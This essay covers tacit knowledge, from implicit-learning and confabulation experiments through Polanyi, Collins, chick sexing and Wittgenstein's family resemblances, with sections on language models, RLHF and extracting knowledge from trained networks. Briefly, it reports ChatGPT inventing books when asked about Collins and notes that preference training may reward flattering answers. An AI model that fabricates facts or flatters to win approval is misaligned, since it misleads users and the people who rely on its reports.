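In a well-known experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues, subjects pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen contained a target. The trials came in sets of seven, and the target's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined its position on trial 7. Over thousands of sets, people got faster at the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules. None of them could even say which four trials mattered.

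But subjects did not need the full rule to get faster. If the target was in one particular quarter on trial 6, two of the quarters were each twice as likely as the other two to contain it on trial 7. A subject who noticed this could have reported it, but Lewicki and colleagues counted only complete sequences as correct answers, so the test failed the information criterion. It probably failed the sensitivity criterion as well, because people often recognise things they cannot recall unaided, and subjects had to recall the sequences without the screen, the buttons or the rhythm of the task to remind them.

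The information criterion also casts doubt on the experiment in which hospital patients began more sentences with "I" or "we" when the experimenter said "good". A patient who thought the experimenter wanted him to talk about himself would have done the same. He would have been conscious of that idea and able to report it, but the experimenter asked about a different one.

Shanks and St. John recommend making the test of awareness as similar as possible to the test of performance. Zoltan Dienes and colleagues did this in 1991 by showing people the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asking which letters could come next. This test was more sensitive than the usual one, in which people judge whole strings, and people showed more knowledge on it than when asked to describe the grammar freely. After reviewing several kinds of experiment, Shanks and St. John concluded that none had satisfactorily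 established unconscious learning.

This conclusion is about consciousness, and it doesn't show that the subjects could state what they knew. They could choose the next letter without stating a rule, just as Berko's children chose *wugs* without stating the rule for plurals. Shanks and St. John accept that people often perform better than they can report, and they regard Lewicki's experiment as a satisfactory example. But they deny that being unable to report something shows that it was learned unconsciously. Their criticism is therefore compatible with tacit knowledge, though much of that knowledge may consist of familiar fragments instead of hidden rules.

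### Later experiments on awareness

Later researchers often asked people how confident they were. One test, which *Learning simple and complex artificial grammars* calls the guessing criterion, counts knowledge as unconscious if people do better than chance on judgments they believe to be guesses. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which subjects who said they were literally guessing were right 65% of the time. The sample was small, and people may say "guess" when they have a slight inkling.

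The best evidence here for Reber's side is a 2012 experiment, *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, which used a test that does not depend on what people mean by "guess". Participants had to pick the string that broke the pattern. Anyone who consciously knew which string was good could have avoided it, but people were quite likely to pick it. This happened even when the bad string broke only a link between distant letters, so knowledge of short fragments does not explain the result.

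People who become aware of the rules still seem to learn them better. In *A Single Paradigm for Implicit and Statistical Learning* (2019), 14 people learned an invented language without being told to look for its grammar. The seven who became aware of the grammatical words and their functions got 80% of trials right, and the other seven got 66%. Guessing would give 50%. *Can adults learn L2 grammar after prolonged exposure under incidental conditions?* (2023) also found that people who became aware of the patterns learned more, though the difference was significant only by the third session. Awareness may improve learning, or people who have learned a lot may be more likely to notice what they have learned.

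### Explaining one's own choices

People's explanations can be wrong as well as incomplete. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people often misstate what influenced them, and added studies of their own.

In the best known of these, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. (Nisbett and Wilson had discovered this by accident. They had been trying to influence people with the smell of the clothes, which did not work.)

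In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which were meant to bring a certain answer to mind later. "Ocean" and "moon", for example, were meant to make students answer Tide when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the intended answer from 10% to 20%. Students who were asked to explain their answers almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could remember them. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

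People also blame things that had no effect. When a power saw ran outside during a film, 55% of the audience said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but their ratings were no lower than those of people who had watched without the noise.

An older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, involves something closer to a skill. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The difficult solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Most said that it had just occurred to them, and one, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly under a third mentioned the moving cord. Some subjects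 had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that this hint had helped and that the moving cord had not.

The professor's account of the monkeys looks like confabulation, a sincere-sounding explanation that does not come from the process it claims to describe. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that, as well as knowing more than we can tell, we "sometimes tell more than we can know". They thought people base such explanations on general theories about what usually causes what.

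Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by having women read a job application for a post at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee at the interview and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged the applicant and said how each fact had influenced them. Other women, who had not read the application, guessed how such facts would influence someone. On the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, and the other women's guesses had a correlation of 0.98. On how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the other women did about as badly.

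A self-report is faithful if it matches how the person behaves, and grounded if the same internal cause produced both the report and the behaviour. The judgments of intelligence show that a report can be faithful without being grounded, because the readers might have produced their accurate reports the same way the outsiders made their guesses. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

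Their evidence has weaknesses, some of which they pointed out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better at predicting the effects than their subjects were at reporting them. Some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The crisis-centre study compared group averages and used only five facts, so it could easily have missed a reader who knew what had influenced her. Critics who reanalysed that study found clear evidence that people had some access to their own mental processes.

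*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) criticises the use of the stocking study on different grounds, arguing that sceptics confuse a decision process with its causes and that only the process is a proper object of introspection. A shopper might accurately report comparing the knit of each pair and choosing the last one, with no way of noticing that the order made a difference. No single choice could reveal this effect, because some shoppers would pick the pair on the right even if order had no influence. The experimenters found it by counting many people's choices.

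The stocking study is also weak evidence for tacit knowledge, because the shoppers' preference for the right-hand side was a bias, not knowledge. It does show that people's sincere and plausible explanations may have little to do with why they acted as they did.

### What surgeons leave out

Even experts can leave out much of a skill when they teach it, though teaching gives them a reason to be complete. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a study in which researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. On average, the experts left out 71% of the relevant knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions.

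The researchers then interviewed the experts using cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for drawing out the knowledge that specialists use. The interviews raised the share of steps the experts described from 44% to 66%. Evidently the experts had been able to state many of the steps they first left out, but had not thought to mention them. The remaining third could be knowledge they were unable to state, or steps that further questions would have brought out. The study included only three experts, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to surgeons in general.

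### Sexing day-old chicks

Telling male from female chicks on the day they hatch is a favourite example of a skill that nobody can explain. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide and say they just see that a chick is male or female. A professional squeezes open the chick's vent, looks at a pinhead-sized bump for about half a second, and sorts up to 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy. It takes years to reach top speed and accuracy.

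For almost two decades, the psychologist Irving Biederman looked on and off at published photographs of the bumps used to sex chicks without seeing how males and females differed. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how he found the difference by talking to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Carlson circled the important region on each photograph, and Biederman and Shiffrar then saw that the bump bulges outward in males and is flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of this. Some professionals already called males "round" and females "pointy", but none remembered seeing such a simple diagram during their training.

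Biederman and Shiffrar put the rule on one page and tested it on novices. Before reading it, the novices classified 60.5% of 18 photographs correctly. After about a minute with the instructions, they got 84%. A group that took the test twice without instructions went from 59% to 54%, so practice does not explain the improvement. Five professionals scored 72%.

The novices had not become better than professionals at the actual job. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can change the pressure to make the bump clearer. When Biederman and Shiffrar adjusted the scores for how common each type was, the gap shrank to about 90% against 84%. The instructions also did not teach anyone to handle a chick, and professionals said they spent years learning unusual types.

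The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the scores. The correlation between the novices' and the professionals' accuracy on each photograph rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards. If the professionals had been using quite different cues, a page about the shape of the bump should not have led novices to make the same mistakes. A short written rule therefore seems to have captured much of the visual part of this supposedly unexplainable skill. Writing the rule took an expert to point to the right place and two psychologists to describe what they saw there.

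### What a sound demonstration requires

To show that people can do something but cannot say how, an experimenter first has to find out what knowledge they are using. The test should include cases in which different rules give different answers, like MVX in the small grammar. It is better to compare trained subjects with people who have studied randomised strings than with people who have had no training, because, according to *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, untrained people judge strings by irrelevant features that do not influence trained people. Over fifty years after Reber's first experiment, Trotter, Monaghan and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Variation Between Artificial Grammar Learning Experiments*, still described what subjects learn as an open question, partly because studies had often mixed several factors that could affect performance.

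The experimenter should then ask about that knowledge straight away, with the material in view, and give credit for partial answers. If people say "I don't know", the experimenter should prompt them, as the surgeons' interviewers did, or show them a sketch, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with Carlson. Correct answers also need checking, because outsiders with no experience of the task might have given the same ones, and agreeing with a sketch is easier than producing the rule oneself.

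Experimenters also have to make clear beforehand what would count as failure. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* criticises researchers who infer that learning was unconscious when people fail a test of awareness, but attribute success on the same test to unconscious intuition. On that reasoning, no result could count against the claim that the learning was unconscious. A forced choice between two strings may show whether people have some knowledge, but to find out whether they can state it, an experimenter has to ask for a statement and check whether it predicts what they do in new cases.

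Even then, the result applies only to the person tested and the way they were asked. Before 1984, when Biederman read about Carlson in a newspaper, chick sexing would have counted, by most tests, as a skill that its experts could not explain.

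## What "cannot be stated" means, and how unstated skill is passed on

Chick sexers said they could not explain how they told males from females, but two psychologists described much of the skill on one page. Other skills are harder to put into words, for different reasons. Someone who says that a skill cannot be stated may mean any of five things.

| Sense | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
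| Not yet stated | Nobody has put the knowledge into words, but someone could | Chick sexing before anyone wrote a clear rule |
| Stateable only by an observer | The person with the skill cannot state it, but someone who studies them can | How Wilbur Wright's riders turned left |
| Useless to a learner | The words exist, but they do not give anyone the skill | A driving manual, to someone who has never seen a car |
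| Too long to state | A full statement would be longer than anyone could write or read | Every muscle movement in a bicycle ride |
| Beyond our concepts | No words or ideas that we have would describe it | A pattern in chess that no player has noticed or named |

Polanyi's best-known formula is a good test of these. A cyclist who starts to tip over, Polanyi says, must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius *r* that depends on the speed *v* and the angle of imbalance *α*:

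*r* ∝ *v*²/*α*

Leaning tips a bicycle towards the inside of the curve, and riding round the curve tips it towards the outside. For small angles the two effects balance when *r* = *v*²/(*gα*), where *r* is the radius of the curve, *v* is the speed, *α* is the lean in radians and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of five degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Doubling the lean halves the radius, and doubling the speed quadruples it.

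Polanyi states in one line how cyclists balance, so this knowledge is not unstated, too long to state or beyond our concepts. Most cyclists could not state the formula, but physicists can, including those who cycle. Polanyi's complaint was that it is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly", because nobody learns to balance by memorising it. The example therefore supports the claim that a statement can be useless to a learner, but not the claim that nobody can say how cyclists balance.

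The formula is also incomplete. A curve of exactly the balancing radius only holds the bicycle at its present lean, and the rider needs a tighter curve to come upright. Polanyi gives a proportion without the constant, so a learner could not use it to work out how tightly to turn. Even a learner who knew the constant would fall off, because nobody can measure a lean and calculate a radius in time.

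The sociologist Collins, who thinks bodily skill is no great mystery, suggested that a robot with quick reactions could ride a bicycle by following Polanyi's formula, and concluded that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". He also mentions cycling on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. A leaning bicycle would take roughly two and a half times as long to fall there, so the rider would have more time to think.

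Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, finds it odd that a robot in a laboratory should change what a cyclist in the street knows. He makes the same point about typing. A skilled typist, a beginner and a typing machine all produce the same page, but the skilled typist knows where the keys are without thinking, the beginner looks for them, and the machine knows nothing. Thornton thinks that Collins has confused a process with someone's knowledge of it. I would make a narrower criticism. The robot shows that an observer has stated a way of balancing, but not whether any cyclist could state one.

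### Collins's three kinds

Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what prevents people from stating it. In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he defines explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can transfer, in the right circumstances, through "strings". A string is any physical thing with a pattern, such as ink on a page or sound waves. The physician Stephen Henry reviews the book in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011) and illustrates its three kinds of tacit knowledge with medical examples.

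Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but goes unstated for ordinary reasons. People may be keeping it secret, or an expert may not realise what a beginner needs to hear. In Henry's example, a doctor who is running late does not notice that the patient is annoyed, though the doctor could have noticed or the patient could have said so. Many of the steps that surgeons left out of their teaching, but supplied when interviewers pressed them, were of this kind.

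Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the human body and its limits. Henry imagines a rash that comes and goes with small changes in temperature and blood antibodies. The patient cannot feel her antibodies, so she cannot say what sets off the rash. But a machine could measure them, and someone might then find an equation that predicts the rash.

Collective tacit knowledge is knowledge of how a group of people lives and talks. One of Henry's patients was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than the last one. To judge that, she had to know what counts as kindness in a doctor, which varies from place to place and changes over time. Collins thinks people could in principle state any relational or somatic knowledge, but nobody can state the collective kind "as far as we can foresee". Collective knowledge comes closest to the "too long to state"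 sense of "cannot be stated", out of the five, because no list of cases would ever be finished.

The three kinds usually occur together, and they feel the same to the person who has them. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may differ from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people in the baker's society expect of bread. Lowney objected that some skills do not divide so neatly. A fighter may respond well to a blow he has never met before, and it is hard to say whether a jazz player's body or musical culture chooses the next chord. Collins replied that he had never meant to assign a whole skill to a single kind. He wrote that hitting the opponent with a baseball bat would be one way to win a martial arts contest, but it would not be a right move, and what makes it wrong is collective.

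### The laser that would not work

Collins came to the subject in the early 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA-laser, a new design that other laboratories had already got working. He had not yet heard of Polanyi. A referee for his first paper told him that he was writing about tacit knowledge.

According to Thornton's account of the study, no one managed to copy the laser from written sources alone. Every scientist who succeeded had got something essential from personal contact with people who already had one. Even a scientist who had built one working laser had trouble building a second.

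Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe one detail that a circuit diagram left out. The laser needed a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, connected by a lead to the laser's top electrode. Anyone working from a circuit diagram would put the capacitor on the bench, and the laser would fail. People who had spent time with a successful group copied the way it mounted the capacitor, upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. This kept the lead short and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) low. Builders could copy the arrangement without understanding why it worked. Later, people explained the difference in terms of inductance, and anyone could then write it down.

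Thornton doubts that this was tacit knowledge at all before then. The builders were not paying attention to the length of the lead, so it is unclear in what sense they knew that it should be short. I think he is right about the lead. But the builders did know how to build a working laser, and they had learned it from other people, so their success was not just luck. The case shows that a group can pass on a successful practice before any of its members knows what makes it successful. If a visitor had asked the builders for their secret, they might have told him everything they knew without mentioning the lead.

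### Can machines acquire the collective kind?

Collins has long argued that machines lack collective tacit knowledge because they do not grow up and work in a society. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2019), he tested Google Translate by translating a cricket sentence, "I field at short leg", into other languages and back into English. It came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers often follow cricket, but from French it came back as "I plant with short leg". He concluded that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, could not master language, and that a machine would have to take part in human life to do so.

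*Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) is a review of that book. Baum agreed that deep learning would probably fall short, but he doubted that a machine had to live among people. About ten years earlier, he had asked specialists whether AI with general abilities would need a robot body, a virtual body, or only a way to exchange text or speech. Most thought text or speech would probably be enough. Language models have since become fluent mainly by training on text, which counts against Collins's view of what fluency requires.

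Collins has changed his position accordingly. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he accepts that neural networks undergo "something much closer to human socialisation" than programs with hand-written rules did, since they pick up language from its use and can keep learning as it changes. But he argues that they still lack an upbringing, because a child learns in the family what lying is and why it matters, whereas developers train a language model first and correct its behaviour afterwards. Collins blames this for the fluent falsehoods such models produce. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his, but one did not exist as far as he could tell and two were other people's with altered titles.

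Collins and Thorne now base their argument mainly on conversation. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the accepted way of detecting the waves. A physics professor had written it and it looked professional, but the physicists recognised it as fringe work and decided not to pursue it. Some had never heard of the author or the journal, and some found the style wrong. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements largely by talking with one another in small groups, and that language models have no access to this talk. They admit that a model might arrive at similar judgements from the written record. They also admit that developers could add speech to the training data, though they think this would be dangerous without boundaries like those scientists keep around their own discussions. In this form, the argument concerns what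 machines have been exposed to, and it gives little reason to think that they could not learn from the same exposure.

They also ran an experiment based on the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat. The contestant should then switch, because the first box has a one in three chance of holding the car and the remaining box has a two in three chance. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 language models a version in which the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 advised switching. Ten people who answered the same question all raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat, in which case it is better to stay.

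The way Collins and Thorne selected the human answers exaggerates the contrast. They discarded four of the fourteen replies, including a "yes" and a "no" given without explanation. Those two people may have treated the question as an ordinary puzzle, as the models did. The models are also long out of date. Collins and Thorne predicted that later models would pass once people had discussed the problem in print, and said that this would reflect changes in human writing, not better reasoning. That could be so, but it means that only an unpublished puzzle can test their claim, and each puzzle will work only once.

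Collins's own experience raises another difficulty for him. He spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without doing their physics, and learned to talk about it so well that they could not tell him from a colleague in a blind test. He takes this as evidence that people can acquire much of a group's knowledge through its language alone. If a sociologist can do this, a machine given the same conversations might be able to as well.

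### Is a file of weights a statement?

Engineers can copy everything training put into a network as a file of numbers. This could be taken to mean that the file states the network's rule, and that no trained network has tacit knowledge in any of the five senses.

There is a good deal to be said for this. The file is exact and leaves nothing out. Anyone who loads it onto a suitable computer has the whole skill at once, which no cookery book has ever achieved. It also seems to satisfy Collins's definition of explicit knowledge, since it is a string that transfers a skill in the right circumstances. He counts building a machine that does a task as one of four ways to make knowledge explicit. (The others are giving a longer explanation, translating it into another form and explaining the process scientifically.)

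On the other hand, Collins says that a book by itself contains only strings and no knowledge, because somebody has to interpret them. Nobody interprets a file of weights in this way. A computer loads it and carries out the arithmetic, and the computer's owner watches the results. Thornton's distinction between a complete record of a process and someone's knowledge of how it works also applies here. Most readers could not learn how to ride from a perfect wiring diagram of a cyclist's brain, or even work out from it that the cyclist could ride.

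Suppose a very small network has a single weight, 1.7. It multiplies the angle at which a bicycle leans by 1.7 and turns the front wheel by the result. The weight is a statement of the rule for a reader who knows what the input and output are. That reader can work out what the network will do at a lean of three degrees, and can see that a weight of 0.2 would be far too low at walking pace.

A large language model has billions of weights, and most of them connect units whose function nobody has identified. To find out from the weights what the model will do in a new case, a reader would have to carry out the whole computation, and doing so would reveal nothing about the next case. A statement of a rule is something people can use to predict and criticise behaviour without running the machine, so the file for a large model specifies its behaviour but does not state the rule. The rule may be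 too long to state, or parts of it may be beyond our concepts, and we can find out which only by studying the network.

Philosophers also use "tacit" for an internal structure that explains a system's behaviour. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) uses the word this way. A network could have such a structure whether or not its weights count as a statement.

### Polanyi's paradox

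In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to an old obstacle in computing. He wanted to explain why computers had taken over bookkeeping and other routine work but not cleaning, persuading or inventing. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People do many tasks by means of knowledge that they cannot state.
2. A computer can do a task only if a programmer writes down a procedure for it.
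3. A programmer can write down a procedure only if somebody can state how people do the task.
4. So computers cannot do those tasks.

Chess had already shown that the third premise is false. Dreyfus argued that grandmasters see the board as a whole, in a way that nobody can fully explain, and predicted that no computer would beat them. Programmers wrote a procedure that searched through possible moves and estimated the strength of the resulting positions, without ever writing down what grandmasters see. According to Collins, everyone was surprised by how little further ahead a computer had to search to win.

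For many tasks nobody could think of a different procedure either. Wladawsky-Berger (2014) summarises two ways Autor saw round the problem. One is to change the surroundings so that the machine needs less skill, as when a factory paints a line on the floor for a robot to follow. The other is machine learning, which removes the second premise. The programmer writes a procedure for learning, and training on examples produces the settings the machine uses to do the task. Nobody has to state how to recognise a face if there are enough photographs labelled with names.

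Training still requires someone to specify what counts as success. This is easy for face recognition, because the name is either right or wrong. But most people could not write down a formula that scores how tactful a letter is, so the difficulty of putting a skill into words seems to return when they have to define success.

### Passing on judgement by comparison

People can often say which of two letters is more tactful, and it turns out that this is enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how to train a network on such choices. A person watches two short clips of a machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, gives each clip a score, and the difference between the scores yields a prediction of the person's choice:

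P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*score of A* − *score of B*))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either. If A scores one point more than B, it predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points more, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people actually made. The machine then practises whatever earns a high score. Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without anyone having to define a backflip in terms of joints and angles. The training used about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

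Developers use the same idea to fine-tune chatbots on responses that people have ranked. The rankers' sense of a good answer passes into the weights without anyone having to state it, but nobody can read the weights to see whether the rankers rewarded good answers or merely long and flattering ones.

Some researchers have therefore tried to turn the choices back into words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a compression problem. A language model receives pairs of answers, each marked to show which one people preferred, and proposes principles that might explain the choices. The method merges similar principles, tests how well each one predicts people's choices and keeps the best. Another model then tries to reproduce the original choices from this short list.

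A list that predicts the rankers' choices well describes those choices accurately, but it may not give the rankers' reasons. "Prefer the longer answer" might predict many choices by people who were looking for thoroughness, and two quite different lists might predict equally well. The choices a list fails to predict could come from carelessness, disagreement between rankers, or judgement that nobody has yet put into words.

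Developers also write principles directly. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI retired much of the detailed guidance on style because it says more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Under the new guidance, a model should serve what people value, within firm limits, and should usually treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. OpenAI is also exploring ways to train models on why the principles matter.

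OpenAI had put the retired rules into words, but no list of rules covers every request, and a model still has to apply even a good rule to the case in front of it. Polanyi made this argument about judges and legal codes. The new document follows the same reasoning, but this makes a model's answers harder for outsiders to check, because "care" leaves far more room for argument than a detailed rule about style. People have to look at what a model does to learn how it understands the word.

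### Getting skill back out of machines

A machine that learns from experts' behaviour can sometimes describe their skill better than they can. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) studies how tutors respond when a child makes a mistake in mathematics, such as answering 99 for 6 times 9 plus 2. Earlier researchers had drawn up a three-step method from interviews with expert tutors. Cho and colleagues instead gave the language model GPT-4o real conversations, with replies by novices and experts, and had it write down the steps that the experts seemed to follow.

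They then asked people with no experience of tutoring mathematics to reply to children's mistakes. They kept the answers of 456 people, some of whom had received the experts' own method, some steps written by GPT-4o, and some no guidance. Steps based on the experts' behaviour brought the novices closer to expert scores than the experts' own method did. The model had mainly picked up how the experts talked to the children.

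This is a clear case of knowledge that an observer can state better than the practitioner, although the comparison was not quite even. The experts' method had three steps, and Cho and colleagues list a flexible format among the conditions for success, so the model may have benefited from being free to say more. GPT-4o also scored the replies. To check its scoring, Cho and colleagues had eight experienced tutors rate a sample without knowing which guidance each reply was based on, and the tutors agreed fairly well with one another.

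A harder case is a skill that the machine did not learn from people. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for activation patterns that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept those that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of the network could learn from example positions.

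Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, saw AlphaZero's moves, and went on to new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new ones. Four players are too few to rule out that practice alone helped them, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some of the knowledge in AlphaZero.

The four grandmasters learned from the positions and the moves, without a written rule. They became slightly better players but could not name what they had learned, which would have given chess a new concept. A skill can therefore pass from a machine to a person without being stated. Polanyi describes human teaching similarly. The pupil has to discover something that the teacher could not tell him, and afterwards he cannot tell it either.

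Eye doctors had examined photographs of the back of the eye for decades without noticing any difference between men's and women's. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018) reports on a network trained with such photographs from more than 280,000 patients. Among other things, the network could predict a patient's sex. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time.

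Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to put into words how men's and women's eyes differ. They trained their own network on the task and wrote down 14 guesses, using images that highlighted the regions it responded to. Nine guesses held up on a fresh set of photographs, and five of those held up on another set. Men's eyes, for example, had longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic nerve.

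They taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had performed at chance before the training and did much better afterward. The tests confirmed that the differences exist in people's eyes, but not that the network relies on them. Still, ordinary words such as "longer" and "darker" were enough to teach the doctors part of a skill that none of them had known existed.

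## Family resemblance: using concepts that have no definition

Men's and women's eyes differed before anyone had described how, so the researchers had something to find. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that for many ordinary words, there is no single feature shared by everything the word describes. In *Philosophical Investigations* (*Philosophische Untersuchungen*, 1953), he asks what board games, card games, ball games and athletic games have in common.

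He tells the reader not to assume that there must be something, but to look. Someone playing patience has no opponent. Ball games usually have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it isn't beating anybody. Skill at tennis is very different from skill at chess. Singing and dancing games are fun, but they lack much of what other games have. (An older translation mentions ring-a-ring-a-roses, in which children dance in a circle and then fall down together.)

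Wittgenstein concluded that games have overlapping similarities, with no feature common to them all. He called these "family resemblances", because relatives share traits such as build, eye colour and way of walking in various combinations. He also compared a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, although no single fibre runs its whole length.

His argument goes roughly as follows:

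1. People use the word "game" competently. They apply it to new activities and teach it to children.
2. No feature belongs to all games and only to games.
3. Overlapping similarities are enough to guide people's use of the word.
4. So people can use a word competently without knowing a definition of it, even an unstated one.

We can draw an exact boundary around a concept for a special purpose, but we don't need one to use the word. The logician Gottlob Frege thought that every concept needs a sharp boundary. He compared a vague concept to a region without clear edges, which he said is not a region at all. Wittgenstein replied that "Stay roughly here" is a good instruction to someone standing in a city square. People could also measure a distance in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives a rug as an example of a borderline case,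 since the same person might count it as furniture one day and not the next.

The claim that games have no common feature should be narrowed to say that no feature belongs to all games and only to games. The games scholar Jesper Juul (2013), in *Ring a Ring o’ Roses as a Game*, points out that all of Wittgenstein's examples involve people taking part in a socially defined activity. Weddings and job interviews do too, so this feature can't define games.

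A definition could also join the features with "or", so that a game is anything with a board, or a ball, or an opponent, and so on. Wittgenstein called this playing with words. He accepted that one could fix a boundary by listing kinds of game, but said that we do not use the word "game" that way. A list made in 1953 would have left out video games, which people readily called games when they appeared.

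### Looking for a hidden feature

In *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts* (1965), the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum objected that Wittgenstein had looked only at the kinds of features a rule book describes. Suppose you see someone shuffle a pack of cards, lay them out in piles and turn them over one at a time. It looks like patience, but they say they are telling fortunes, so it is not a game. Likewise, two boys in an angry fight may look very much like wrestlers in a match, but they are not playing a game.

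Mandelbaum thought the family metaphor supported the same conclusion. Strangers who look alike are not a family, because family members share an ancestor, which is a fact about how they are related rather than a feature of their faces. Games might similarly share a purpose, such as the potential to absorb players or spectators for no practical end. Mandelbaum thought people should look for a common feature among such relations and purposes rather than among visible resemblances, though he did not insist that games must have one.

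The fortune-teller example shows that visible resemblance is not enough to make something a game. It doesn't show that all games have the same purpose. People play for fun, money, exercise and company, and these purposes may overlap like the fibres. The purpose Mandelbaum suggests would also cover novels and concerts. Odai Al Zoubi argues that Wittgenstein meant to include many kinds of relation, not only similarity. On that reading, a shared purpose or origin could be another.

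Mandelbaum mainly wanted to know whether anyone can define art. *Family Resemblances, Relationalism, and the Meaning of 'Art'* reports that definitions based on relations of this sort have since become very common in the philosophy of art, a trend it opposes.

### Suits's definition of playing a game

In *What Is a Game?* (1967), Bernard Suits set out to define game-playing by proposing simple definitions and looking for counterexamples. He first proposed that players deliberately choose inefficient means. A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole would carry it there. But a golfer wants to do it in as few strokes as possible, and pursues that goal as efficiently as he can.

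One possible definition of games, as activities in which the rules are part of the goal, is too broad. It fits golf, where a player who lies about his score may get the trophy but has not won. Suits tested the definition on the imaginary Professor Snooze, who is asleep beside a man-eating plant. A rescuer obeys a "Keep off the grass" sign and runs to fetch a pole long enough to prod Snooze without leaving the path. That does seem like a game. But if a murderer is approaching Snooze, and the rescuer tries to save him without killing the murderer because killing is wrong, nobody would call this a game, even though the rule is again part of the goal.

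Suits decided that the difference lies in why people accept the rule. Someone with moral objections to killing has a reason that goes beyond the rescue, whereas players accept the rules of a game only because this makes the activity possible. His definition therefore has four parts: a player tries to bring about some state of affairs, uses only means that the rules permit, has fewer means available than without the rules, and accepts this limit just to make the activity possible. In chess, the state of affairs is a trapped enemy king. A player could also trap the king by moving a knight illegally, but would then not be playing chess.

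The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *Games and the Good*, quotes Suits's later summary of the idea, that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Mandelbaum had this kind of feature in mind, one that nobody can see by looking at the cards. It also explains why the fortune-teller is not playing a game.

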